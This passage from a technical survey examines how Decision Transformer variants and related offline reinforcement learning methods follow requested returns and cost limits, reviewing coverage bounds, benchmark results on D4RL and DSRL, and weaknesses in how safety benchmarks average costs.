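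The later analysis by Štrupl and colleagues is more favourable. They prove that repeated training reaches the best policy in deterministic environments and comes close to it in environments that are close enough to deterministic. For the plain method, they could prove the second result only in special cases, such as when the nearby deterministic environment has a single best policy. A modified version, which mixes some uniformly random behaviour into every new policy, needs no such restrictions. From the second round on, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can change the learned policy abruptly, even where the success rate changes only slightly. These results hold for finite environments with exact fitting and unlimited samples. A Decision Transformer corresponds to roughly one round of this training, so it avoids the problems caused by repetition, but it still learns from whatever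 mixture of behaviour the records contain.

### When the records hold too few examples

The Bayes formula divides by P(z | s), the probability of the requested outcome in the records. If that probability is zero, the formula has no answer, and the model's behaviour depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. If it is merely small, a further difficulty arises, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues captured in a bound for returns. Bai and colleagues extended the bound to a return and a cost requested together:

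mismatch ≤ C × ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The mismatch is the gap between the requested total and the expected total under a perfectly trained policy. H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is an upper limit on the probability that a step deviates from its usual reward, cost or next situation. The coverage α is a lower limit on the probability that a recorded episode, from any starting situation, ends with exactly the requested return and cost. C is a fixed constant, which equals 1 in the earlier bound for returns, where rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. The bound also requires the request to shrink at each step by whatever that step usually delivers. The running subtraction of return-to-go and cost-to-go meets this requirement.

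Take an environment in which one step in a thousand deviates (ε = 0.001), a request that one recorded episode in 200 matches (α = 0.005), and episodes of 100 steps. With C = 1, the bound is

0.001 × (200 + 2) × 10,000 = 2,020

If each step costs at most 1, no episode can cost more than 100, so a bound of 2,020 rules out nothing. The bound would fall below 100 only if fewer than about one step in 20,000 deviated. The formula is useful for showing which factors matter, but it does not predict how large the error will be.

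The term ε/α reflects how many of the matching episodes could be due to chance deviations. If one step in a thousand deviates, about 10% of 100-step episodes contain at least one deviation, while only 0.5% of episodes match the request. Every matching episode could therefore have reached the requested total because of a deviation, and a policy that imitates those episodes would be copying actions that may not produce that total again. If half of all episodes matched, deviations could account for only a minority of them, and the bound would drop to 40. If ε is zero, the bound is zero at any positive coverage, because a sequence of actions that produced the requested total once will produce it again.

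Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to constant factors in some problems. In the simplest, the only available action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. A request for 1 has coverage ε, and because the policy can only take that action, it falls short of the request by 1 − ε on average.

As printed, the cost inequality of Bai and colleagues subtracts the achieved cost from the requested cost, so it limits only how far the achieved cost can fall below the request, which is the harmless direction for a safety cost. They interpret it as a limit on mismatch in either direction. Their proof bounds absolute differences at the key steps, so a similar limit on how far the cost can exceed the request probably holds, but the stated theorem does not provide one.

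Asking for two things at once makes coverage much smaller. If 10% of recorded rounds earn a reward of 80 and 5% have a cost of 10, only 0.5% have both, assuming independence. In practice the two are rarely independent. Fast rounds tend to be the dangerous ones, so the true share may be far below 0.5%. Bai and colleagues conclude that simply entering a high return and a low cost is unreliable on such data, and their training method gives extra weight to episodes that combine the two.

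With a finite dataset, coverage matters even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a second bound, for the return lost through imperfect training. This bound also grows with 1/α and H², and it shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. It requires coverage in every situation along the way, for whatever part of the request remains at that point. For example, a robot whose cost-to-go has fallen to −2 has no coverage.

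They also describe a fully deterministic problem in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with episode length. After a first choice, one branch can yield up to 1 point per step and the other up to half a point, but the recorded policy rarely took the rewarded action on the better branch. Totals of up to half a point per step are therefore more typical of the worse branch, and a policy asked for such a total will usually choose that branch. Only a higher total would reveal the better branch, and the probability of seeing one is at most 10^(−H/2), where H is the number of steps. For an episode of 20 steps, that is one in ten billion. Requests for up to half a point per step can still succeed, since the worse branch can deliver them, but higher requests are out of reach.

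Conditioning is limited because it learns from the totals of whole episodes. Suppose one recorded driver is always careful at the first crossing and careless at the second, and another does the reverse. A driver could take both crossings carefully, but no recorded round has that total, and more recordings of the same two drivers will not produce one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned policies cannot, in general, combine good parts of different episodes, even with infinite data. Methods based on dynamic programming can, because they estimate the value of individual steps and chain the estimates, so they need examples of each step and not of each total.

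An engineer can estimate the coverage α by counting the recorded rounds whose cost matches the request. If about 50 of 10,000 rounds match, α is about 0.005. When cost varies continuously, no round will match exactly, so the engineer has to count rounds within a band around the requested cost. The better the network generalises from neighbouring levels, the wider this band can be. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a sufficiently simple and structured model can learn about high returns from low-return episodes, so a low count suggests that conditioning may fail but doesn't prove that it will.

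### When the environment is known

Neither luck nor coverage prevents an exact result if the designer knows how probable each of the environment's responses is. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) study environments with finitely many situations, none of which can recur within an episode. For a single quantity such as cost, they compute the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can attain. Mixing policies can produce any expected total between the two.

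With the two roads, the robot can achieve any expected cost from 2 to 3. It achieves 2.4 by taking the shortcut with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. A request for 0 is outside the range, so the designer can reject it before the robot sets out.

For longer episodes, it would be enough to choose randomly between the lowest-cost and highest-cost policies at the start. Dima and colleagues instead have the agent choose at each step, which leaves more freedom. The agent first picks a candidate action by any criterion the designer likes. If the current request lies within the range attainable after that action, the agent can take it. If not, the agent randomises between the candidate and an action that misses the request in the opposite direction, so that the average matches the request.

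Their rule for updating the request also differs from the subtraction used in Decision Transformers. Suppose a second stretch follows the road, on which the robot can achieve any expected cost from 1 to 5, and the request for the whole trip is 5. After choosing the shortcut, the robot can achieve expected totals from 3 + 1 = 4 to 3 + 5 = 8. The request lies a quarter of the way up this range. On the second stretch, the robot therefore aims for a quarter of the way from 1 to 5, which is 2, whether the shortcut cost 0 or 30. The expected total is 3 + 2 = 5, as requested.

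With subtraction, a lucky robot would have 5 left and would use all of it. An unlucky robot would have −25 left and could not get its remaining cost below 1. The expected total would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 31 = 7.6. However, the nine trips in ten with good luck would average exactly 5, whereas the rule of Dima and colleagues gives an average of 2 after good luck and 32 after bad luck. Subtraction brings most trips closer to the request but moves the overall average further from it.

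The guarantee therefore covers only the expectation, and an operator who wants a limit on every trip needs to make a different request. Dima and colleagues allow the controlled quantity to be an event, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so its expected total is its probability. If the description of the situation includes the cost so far, the operator can ask for at most a 5% probability that the final cost exceeds 10. The algorithm can also control several quantities together. For a return and a cost, the attainable pairs form a polygon, and three suitably chosen policies are enough to reach any given point in it. Any remaining freedom can be used to reduce the variance of the total or avoid side effects.

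All this requires a correct model of the environment that is small enough to compute with, which a robot among pedestrians does not have. Dima and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could approximate the reference policies and their expected totals when the probabilities are unknown. They report encouraging preliminary experiments for a single quantity, but a request that relies on learned estimates is only as exact as those estimates.

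## Testing a policy that is asked for a reward level

In the paper that introduced the Decision Transformer, Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range on Atari games and simulated robots, and plotted it against the achieved return. The two were highly correlated on every task. They matched almost perfectly on some tasks, including the game Pong and two two-legged robots, HalfCheetah, which runs, and Walker, which walks. In the game Seaquest, a high enough request even produced returns above the best recorded episode.

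Chen and colleagues made their robot plots using only "medium-replay" data, the most varied of the three main kinds of dataset that the D4RL benchmark has for these robots. Medium-replay data contain what an agent did while it was still learning, so the returns vary widely. "Medium" data come from one fixed policy at about a third of expert performance, and "medium-expert" data are an equal mixture of data from that policy and from an expert.

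The match also can't have held over the whole scale. D4RL scores put a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100, and the Decision Transformer's reported score on HalfCheetah medium-replay data was 36.6, so requests far above that must have fallen short. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested requests for returns beyond those in the data on three Walker datasets. The Decision Transformer's return levelled off, while that of a simpler network, RvS, dropped steeply on the medium-replay data. They counted levelling off as reliable because they wanted high returns and an excessive request didn't reduce them, but the request no longer controls the return where the curve is flat.

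Later descriptions of the method often leave out these limits. According to the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the desired return "acts like a command", and *Decision Titan* (2026) describes conditioning on the return-to-go as a way to specify an episode's return. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the requested return only as a setting that may need tuning to get the best score. This view fits the usual practice of requesting one high return, and it doesn't require the achieved return to match the request.

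### What later tests found

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, 2024) tested how closely returns matched requests on all three kinds of data and four robots, including the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For each dataset, they cut off the lowest and highest 5% of recorded returns and spaced seven requests evenly over the remaining range. They trained three models per method and ran each for 100 episodes at every request. They then put the errors on a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100.

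On this scale, a policy that always delivered 50 would have a mean absolute error of 28.6. The Decision Transformer's error, averaged over the four robots, was 12.7 on medium-replay data, 17.3 on medium-expert data and 28.5 on medium data. For HalfCheetah alone, it was 7.2 on medium-replay data and 36.9 on medium data. The 2021 result therefore holds up fairly well on the kind of data that produced it, but on medium data the Decision Transformer's average error was almost the same as that of a policy that always delivered 50.

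Some of the varied datasets were exceptions too. On Ant medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer earned about the same return whatever return was requested. Its return-to-go should have reached zero at the end of the episode, but for every request it fell in an almost straight line and ended far below zero, because the robot kept collecting reward at the same rate after it had earned the requested return.

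In *Double Check My Desired Return*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the Decision Transformer on Hopper medium-replay data. It followed the requested return where the data contained many episodes with similar returns, but missed it where such episodes were scarce and above the highest recorded return. They also tested it in EpiCare, a simulation of patients who receive a series of treatments, requesting 40% and 80% of the highest recorded return. Doubling the request hardly changed the average return or the number of adverse events.

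The most negative result comes from Yang and Zhang, who reported almost no response to the request in HalfCheetah. Their sweep ran from a score of 0 to a score of 100 for every dataset, including those whose recorded behaviour is far from expert. This makes the error hard to interpret, because a policy can follow every request it is able to meet and still have a large error. Suppose c is the policy's highest score and the requests are evenly spaced. Then

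RMSE if it meets every request up to c and delivers c above that = √((100 − c)³ / 300)

RMSE if it always delivers c = √((c³ + (100 − c)³) / 300)

On HalfCheetah medium-replay data, with c = 36.6, the two formulas give an error of 29.1 for a policy that follows the request and 31.8 for one that ignores it. The Decision Transformer's error was 30.9, which by itself barely shows which kind of policy it is. Most of the error comes from requests that were too high for the policy to reach. On medium data, with c = 42.6, the formulas give 25.1 and 29.8. The reported error was 29.2, close to that of a policy that ignores the request, which agrees with the result of Tanaka and colleagues.

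### Why the request has so little effect

Hindsight labelling trains the network to predict the recorded action. The return-to-go helps only if it contains information about that action that the situation and recent steps don't. Suppose a hurried driver and a cautious driver produced the delivery robot's records. After twenty steps, the speed and steering make it obvious which of them is driving, so the next action is easy to predict. The network can then reach a low prediction error while almost ignoring the return-to-go.

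Chen and colleagues suggested a similar reason why their model benefits from seeing recent steps. The history may let it infer which policy produced the actions. When they removed the history and left only the current step, the score in Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. During a live run, however, the recent actions are the model's own, so a run that starts in the hurried style probably continues in it, even when little of the requested reward is left.

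If all the records come from one policy, the return input is even less useful for predicting actions. Returns in such data differ partly because of stumbles and starting positions, and good episodes contain much the same actions as mediocre ones. On HalfCheetah medium data, the Decision Transformer scored 42.6 when asked for a high return, while plain imitation without a return input scored 43.1.

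Tanaka and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the network. In a transformer, each input token receives information from the others through attention, a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. The Decision Transformer predicts an action from the token for the current state. On Ant medium-replay data, that token's first-layer attention went mostly to other state tokens and very little to the returns-to-go. This is consistent with the policy's weak response to the requested return, but low attention in one layer doesn't prove that the request has no influence in later layers.

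Nguyen and colleagues tested this more directly by joining the return-to-go and the state into a single token, so that the attention layers could not use one without the other. The achieved return then followed the requested return closely, but it fell quickly once the request exceeded the recorded returns. The original model had a separate return token, which allowed it to ignore unrealistically high requests and apparently also many reasonable ones.

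Methods that push towards high estimated value have a different problem. QT, which was much worse than the Decision Transformer at matching requests, trains its policy to minimise

‖π(s, R) − a‖² − η Q(s, π(s, R))

Here a is the recorded action, R is the requested return, and Q is a second network's estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. The first term trains the policy to imitate the recorded action. The second term, weighted by η, lowers the loss when the policy chooses an action with a higher estimated value. It does this whether the request is for 20 or 100, so it pulls the policy towards the same action in both cases.

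### A separate path for the return

The remedy of Tanaka and colleagues, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT), takes the returns-to-go out of the main input sequence and feeds them in again at two points:

1. The network first applies ordinary attention to the states and actions alone.
2. Each state or action token then attends to the returns-to-go and to nothing else. Since the weights still add up to 1, all of this attention goes to the request. The network adds the result to the token, with a scaling factor that it learns.
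3. After each of these stages, the network rescales and shifts every token by amounts computed from the return-to-go at the same step.

The training objective is still to predict the recorded action. Errors fell on average for all three kinds of data:

| Data (average over four robots) | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

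Tanaka and colleagues report an overall reduction in error of 44.6% for the robots and 65.5% for four Atari games. The paper's introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4% instead, which look like the share of the error that remained. The Atari figure depends heavily on one game, Qbert, where the error fell from 184.1 to 40.7. Without Qbert, the reduction is about half.

How strongly the return changes the other tokens seems to matter more than how much attention it gets. Tanaka and colleagues tested the attention from the second step, which forces the network to attend to the return, without the learned scaling or the third step. The error on medium-replay data fell by 26% for Ant, 15% for HalfCheetah, 13% for Walker and 1% for Hopper. The full method reduced it by 50% to 85%.

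RADT barely reduced the error on HalfCheetah medium data, from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in that dataset. A better way of feeding the return into the model can't supply examples of behaviour that are missing from the data.

RADT also did badly when Yang and Zhang retrained it and tested it over the full scale. On HalfCheetah medium-replay data, Tanaka and colleagues had measured an error of only 1.8 within the recorded range, but Yang and Zhang obtained an RMSE of 50.2, against 30.9 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. RADT's best score on these data is 41.3. If it met every request up to that score, its RMSE would be 26 if it stayed at 41.3 for higher requests and 56 if it scored 0 on them. The measured RMSE is closer to 56, which suggests that RADT's return dropped sharply outside the data, as it did for the joined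 tokens of Nguyen and colleagues, though differences in training may also have contributed.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, arrived at a related design for another reason. Earlier returns-to-go differ from the current one only by rewards already received, so they add no information about what remains to be earned. Their network therefore uses only the latest value, which rescales the output just before the network predicts an action. This raised scores on the standard benchmark, but the reported results are about high returns, so they don't show whether the policy also follows a request for a lower return.

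### Checking several actions against the request

Pei and colleagues leave the return in the main sequence and add a check before each action. Their model, Doctor, trains on recorded sequences with most of the entries hidden and learns to fill them in. It also learns to estimate the value of an action, meaning roughly the return to expect if the agent takes it and then continues as well as the data allow. At every step of a live run, the program does the following:

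1. It draws 300 returns from a narrow band around the current request. The band extends 5% of the highest recorded return in either direction.
2. For each of these returns, the model proposes an action and estimates its value.
3. The program picks the action whose estimated value is nearest to the request.
4. After the action, it subtracts the reward received from the request and repeats the procedure.

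If 60 points of the requested reward remain and three of the proposed actions have estimated values of 54, 61 and 75, the program chooses the action valued at 61. A method like QT would favour the one valued at 75.

On Hopper and Walker medium-replay data, Doctor stayed closer to the diagonal than the Decision Transformer, even after Pei and colleagues had removed the episodes with the highest returns. Part of the improvement comes from the training with hidden entries, since an older model trained that way, MTM, also did better than the Decision Transformer. To isolate the check, they removed it from Doctor and measured the mean absolute error on medium data:

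| Robot | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Hopper | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Walker | 28.6 | 12.0 |

The gain for Hopper is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the other two gains are more convincing. Doctor matched the requested reward poorly with only two candidates, and improved as the number rose towards 300. The extra computation is small because the model processes all candidates in one batch. A step took 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.010 for the Decision Transformer.

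Low requests are harder for this method. In a small maze where the reward grows as the agent approaches a goal, requests of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. The request of 10 may have been out of reach, since Pei and colleagues note that even a motionless agent earns some reward there. The selection rule also has a weakness, because the estimated value assumes that the agent performs well after the current action. If the agent can still earn 80 and one slow step lowers its return by one point, every candidate action has a value of about 79 or 80, and none is near a request of 40. Pei and colleagues argue that the rule works for low requests because a suitable action may exist, but there may be no such action.

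In the clinical simulation, Doctor had higher average returns with the higher request than with the lower one. It also had more adverse events, though both settings had fewer than plain imitation of the recorded clinicians. Because the test used only two requests, it shows the direction of the response but gives little evidence of its accuracy.

### Penalising values in the wrong order

In Yang and Zhang's method, Q-Align DT, the estimated value affects training and plays no part in choosing actions during a live run. They start with a value estimator trained on the recorded data, and training then repeats these steps:

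1. The policy predicts actions for a recorded stretch with its recorded returns-to-go.
2. It predicts them again after the program has shifted all those returns-to-go up or down by the same random amount, δ.
3. The estimator computes a value for both sets of actions.
4. If a higher request led to a lower value, or a lower request to a higher value, the policy pays a penalty equal to the difference. If the order is right, it pays nothing.

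The penalty comes on top of the usual loss for imitating the recorded data. In symbols, with â for the action at the original request and â′ for the action at the shifted request, each step adds

λ × |Q(s, â′) − Q(s, â)| if Q(s, â′) − Q(s, â) has the opposite sign to δ, and 0 otherwise

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Only the order counts. The robot described earlier, whose costs rose from 35 to 55 as the requests rose from 10 to 50, would pay no penalty under an equivalent rule for costs. Agreement with the actual numbers has to come from the imitation loss, whose labels are true returns.

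The estimator trains alongside the policy. When it looks ahead to the next step, it uses the action the policy would take if asked for a higher return than the recorded one. Without this, it would mostly learn the value of the average behaviour in the data and give little guidance towards better behaviour.

Yang and Zhang also added a convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the five before it and may help to spread information about the return. They measured the RMSE with each part on its own, and also with the estimator frozen after its initial training:

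| Data (average over three robots) | Decision Transformer | Convolution only | Penalty only | Both (Q-Align DT) | Both, frozen estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 20.3 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 24.5 |
| Medium | 25.3 | 20.3 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| Medium-expert | 18.5 | 19.4 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 16.9 |

In the main comparison, the average error over all nine datasets fell from 21.4 to 9.0. Some of this improvement comes from a higher maximum. On HalfCheetah medium data, Q-Align reached a score of 65.3, compared with the Decision Transformer's 42.6, so it could meet many requests that were too high for the Decision Transformer. With c = 65.3, a policy that follows every request up to its maximum would have an RMSE of 11.8, and one that always delivers its maximum would have an RMSE of 32.7. Q-Align's error was 12.4, so it seems to follow requests very closely up to its maximum,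 and most of the remaining error comes from requests above that. On HalfCheetah medium-expert data, where its top score was 98.8, the error was only 1.2.

RADT still did better on two of the three Hopper datasets, with errors of 6.5 against 10.1 on medium-replay data and 8.2 against 11.7 on medium-expert data, so no method was best on every dataset.

Higher requests also made the HalfCheetah robot run faster, and lower ones made it move more cautiously. Yang and Zhang then used the return request to control speed in a task that penalises any deviation from a set speed. They found suitable requests for the slowest and fastest speeds by trial and interpolated between them. The average penalty over an episode was 142.3, compared with 764.6 for the Decision Transformer under the same procedure. The advantage was less consistent at higher speeds, and RADT did better at three of the seven speeds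 tested. Yang and Zhang also noticed that the policy sometimes put off earning its return until late in the episode. An operator who stopped such a run early would get a smaller share of the requested return than the elapsed time suggests.

### Where the penalty fails

The last column of the table of errors shows how much Q-Align depends on its value estimator. With the estimator frozen, the method was less accurate than the ordinary Decision Transformer on medium-replay and medium data. Most of the loss of accuracy occurred at low requests, where the robot often collapsed within the first few steps and earned almost nothing instead of the modest return requested. Above a certain request, it suddenly began to move properly.

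Low requests were the most likely to make the robot fall, though an operator might expect them to be the safe choice. Yang and Zhang suspect that the frozen estimator stays too close to the average recorded behaviour. Many behaviours earn a low return, and their estimated values differ little, so the penalty gives weak and noisy guidance. The same collapse appeared when the estimator kept training but looked ahead using the recorded request instead of a higher one.

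A stronger version of the penalty, which gave the policy a bonus for widening the gap in value even when the order was already right, also failed. When the policy was asked for a high reward, the score on medium data fell from 102.5 to 42.9 for Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 for Walker. HalfCheetah was hardly affected. Yang and Zhang think the bonus pushes the policy towards actions whose values the estimator can't estimate reliably.

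The estimator is also much less reliable when rewards are rare. On Hopper medium data, the rank correlation between its estimates and the actual returns was 0.94. In AntMaze, where the Ant robot must find its way to a goal and is rewarded only for reaching it, the correlation was 0.36 on one dataset and 0.26 on a more varied one. On the more varied dataset, Q-Align scored 73.2 when asked for a high return, compared with 83.7 for QT. Yang and Zhang measured how closely the return followed the request only on the nine Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker datasets, where the robot receives a reward at every step.

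## Testing a policy that is given a cost limit

A policy can take a cost limit as an input and still exceed it. Liu and colleagues added this input to a Decision Transformer and tested it in Car-Run, a task in which a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries. When they requested a cost of 10, its average cost was 118. The policy also exceeded the limit in the other four tasks. Their Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) takes the same inputs but is trained differently, and its average cost stayed within the limit in all five tasks.

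### The Constrained Decision Transformer

In its usual settings, CDT reads the last ten steps. Each step consists of a return-to-go, a cost-to-go, a situation and an action. The network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the program draws the next action from it. Training minimises

−log π(recorded action | inputs) − λ × H(π)

where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and λ is a weight. Liu and colleagues prefer random actions because a deterministic policy can make the same small error at every step, and these errors add up over an episode.

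CDT also changes the training data. Suppose the best recorded delivery round with a cost of 10 or less earned 70 points at a cost of 8. No recorded round earned 80 points within a cost of 10, so the program makes an example for that request by copying the 70-point round and adding 10 to every return-to-go and 2 to every cost-to-go. It repeats this for many randomly drawn costs, each paired with a return that is too high for it. These copies teach the policy to fall short on reward rather than exceed the cost when it can't meet both requests. Because the copied round cost 8 but is labeled 10, CDT already has some training examples in which the requested cost is a limit.

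The best recorded round may have been lucky. To reduce this risk, the program draws its copies from several rounds close to the best ones and filters out episodes with unusual combinations of reward and cost.

The table shows the average cost for a limit of 10, over 20 episodes for each of three training runs.

| Version | Ant-Run | Car-Circle | Car-Run | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
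| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 13.2 | 21.4 | 118.3 | 23.8 | 44.3 |
| CDT without relabelled copies | 15.3 | 13.8 | 18.9 | 13.5 | 15.3 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 14.2 | 14.3 | 175.3 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| CDT | 8.3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 5.8 |

Both changes matter a great deal. The entropy term matters much less, since removing it pushed only Car-Circle over the limit, to 10.7. Imitating only the recorded episodes that stayed within the limit, a much simpler method, was also safe in all five tasks. CDT's advantage over this method is its higher average reward, 83 compared with 71, on a scale from the lowest recorded reward (0) to the highest (100).

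Liu and colleagues then kept one trained policy per task, fixed the requested return and varied the requested cost. The achieved cost rose with the request but stayed below it, and levelled off for requests above the highest recorded cost. They compared this with a policy that receives the original limit at every step, without a countdown. That policy adapted somewhat within the recorded range, but above it the cost rose sharply in Car-Run and the reward fell in the other tasks.

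The data were unusually good for this purpose. The researchers trained an agent while gradually raising its cost limit, then thinned out the episodes so that they covered the combinations of reward and cost more evenly. A company's own records would probably cluster around its usual way of driving. CDT also needs the cost of each step immediately, so that it can subtract it from the remaining limit. It can't do this if the company learns about near misses from complaints the next day.

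### Whether the limit matters in the data

A policy can stay within a limit without responding to it, if the most rewarding behaviour happens to be safe. Liu and colleagues propose a measure of this that an engineer can compute from the records:

ε = highest reward among episodes with cost ≤ κ − highest reward among episodes with cost ≥ κ

Here κ is the limit. If ε is positive, the recorded episode with the highest reward is within the limit, and a policy that only maximizes reward may well be safe. If ε is negative, the highest rewards come from episodes that exceed the limit.

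To test this, they removed the episodes that combined high reward with excessive cost and trained an ordinary Decision Transformer, which has no cost input. Its average cost fell from 24.7 to 9.1 in Ant-Run and from 46.9 to 10.3 in Drone-Run, again with a limit of 10. Safe results on data with a positive ε are therefore weak evidence that a policy follows the cost limit it is given. ε can only be compared between datasets for the same task, and a single lucky episode can distort it.

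### DSRL and its "safe" verdict

Most later tests use DSRL, a benchmark with 38 tasks from three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 tasks, in which robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects or follow a circle near hazards, or run under a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight running and circling tasks, including the five above. The other nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and differ in road difficulty and traffic density.

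Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, follow the benchmark's usual procedure. They test each method at limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. At each limit, they run 20 episodes for each of three training runs. They average the normalised cost over all limits, training runs and episodes, and count a method as safe on a task if this average is below 1.

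A policy can pass this test while ignoring the limit. Suppose it always incurs a cost of 34 in a Safety-Gymnasium task. With limits of 20, 40 and 80, its normalised costs are 1.7, 0.85 and 0.425, which average 0.99. It would count as safe on the benchmark, although it exceeds the tightest limit by 70%. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, a policy with a constant cost of 17 would pass in the same way.

Averages also hide violations in practice. On the MetaDrive task with an easy road and sparse traffic, Su and colleagues' method has an average normalised cost of 0.70 in the main results. A separate table gives the normalised cost by limit, which is 0.26 at a limit of 10, 1.08 at 20 and 0.81 at 40. An operator who needs a limit of 20 would not learn from the average that the method exceeds it. The main results also give only mean costs, so they don't show how many individual episodes went over.

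The verdict can also change when someone else trains the same model. Bai and colleagues retrained CDT and tested it on 34 of the 38 tasks. CDT is unsafe on 11 of these tasks in their results and on 13 in those of Su and colleagues, and the verdict differs on six tasks. In PointPush2, where a robot pushes an object past hazards, CDT's normalised cost is 0.65 in one set of results and 1.69 in the other. A result slightly below 1 is therefore little assurance that the model will be safe if an operator retrains it.

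### One policy at two limits

When Wachi and colleagues tested CDT policies, they requested the highest recorded return at each cost limit. The policies sometimes exceeded the limit and sometimes stayed further below it than necessary. The gap between the limit and the actual cost varied with the task and the trained model.

Their benchmark used the same trained policies at cost limits of 20 and 40. The table gives the average cost over five runs, converted from normalised cost.

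| Task | Cost at limit 20 | Cost at limit 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 18.0 | 44.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 44.6 | 31.6 |
| Car-Circle | 19.6 | 39.6 |
| Drone-Run | 6.8 | 35.6 |
| Drone-Circle | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Ant-Velocity | 7.2 | 32.4 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 2.4 | 22.4 |

Car-Circle comes close to perfect agreement. In Ant-Circle, an operator who lowered the limit from 40 to 20 for extra safety would have raised the average cost by 13 points, because the policy exceeded the limit of 20 but stayed below the limit of 40. In Ant-Run, the policy met the limit of 20 but exceeded the limit of 40. No task exceeded both limits, so testing at only one would have missed every violation at the other.

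Staying well below the cost limit is only a problem if a higher cost would bring more reward. The Walker2d policy had almost no cost at either limit and earned about the same reward as most of its competitors. The Hopper policy was needlessly cautious at the limit of 20. It earned a reward of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with a different pair of requests it earned 0.83 at a cost of 8.4.

Wachi and colleagues also derive a formula for the gap, which helps to explain why one policy can miss in both directions:

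achieved − requested ≈ (H² / √n) × F(z)

H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of recorded episodes, and z is the requested pair of return and cost. F is a smooth random function with an average of zero, whose shape depends on which episodes are in the dataset. F is fixed for any one trained policy, so running the policy again will not average the error away. For example, F may be positive near a requested cost of 20 and negative near 40. A larger dataset should shrink the error. The formula leaves out a small bias and requires a nearly deterministic environment, some coverage of the request and a well-behaved network.

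These results look worse than the original sweep, where the achieved costs stayed below the requested ones. The difference may come from the datasets or from the reward request, since often no recorded episode achieved both the highest recorded return and the low cost requested with it.

### Why matching the cost is the wrong goal

Bai and colleagues object to matching return and cost in the same way. Su and colleagues also object, and call this a symmetry fallacy. They argue that cost determines which policies are acceptable, and reward ranks those policies.

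Estimation errors also affect reward and cost differently. As Liu and colleagues point out, if an estimator overrates the reward of every policy by 5 points, the best policy is still ranked first. But if it underrates every cost by 5 points, a policy with a true cost of 14 appears to satisfy a limit of 10. They use this to explain why older methods, which estimate the cost and penalise it during training, often produced unsafe or overcautious policies on offline data.

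Matching the cost also wastes data. A model that treats a request for 10 as a target learns mainly from episodes that cost about 10, which may be few, although the operator would accept episodes that cost 3 or 6 just as readily. Su and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified driving task that rewards speed but penalises speeds above 10. A policy trained only on driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often exceeded the limit. A policy also trained on slower driving stayed below the limit with a margin.

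### Relabelling every safe episode with the limit

The method of Su and colleagues, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), deletes all episodes that cost more than the limit κ. It then shifts the labels of the others so that they all start at κ:

new cost-to-go = old cost-to-go + (κ − total cost of the episode)

Suppose the limit is 10 and a recorded delivery round has step costs of 1, 2, 0 and 3. The ordinary cost labels before each step are 6, 5, 3 and 3. B2R changes them to 10, 9, 7 and 7, so the round ends with 4 points unused. It leaves the reward labels unchanged. The network also encodes the order of steps differently, using relative positions.

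The old cost-to-go is the total cost minus the cost so far. The shift replaces the total cost with κ, so the new label is κ minus the cost so far and no longer contains any information about the future. A robot's countdown during a live round is the same quantity, which removes a mismatch between training and use.

The filter can still mislead the policy by keeping risky rounds that turned out well by luck. In the earlier example, a safe road always costs 2, and a shortcut costs 0 nine times in ten and 30 otherwise. With a limit of 10, the filter removes only the shortcut rounds that cost 30. A policy that imitated the remaining rounds without regard to reward would take the shortcut 47% of the time.

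B2R was safe on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks, compared with 21 for CDT in the same table. Plain imitation of safe episodes was safe on 31, so much of B2R's safety comes from the filter alone. B2R earned more reward than plain imitation, averaging 0.42 against 0.34 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.62 against 0.52 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.72 against 0.18 in MetaDrive. Su and colleagues tested the relabelling by removing it on nine tasks, which raised the cost in nearly all of them and left the reward about the same.

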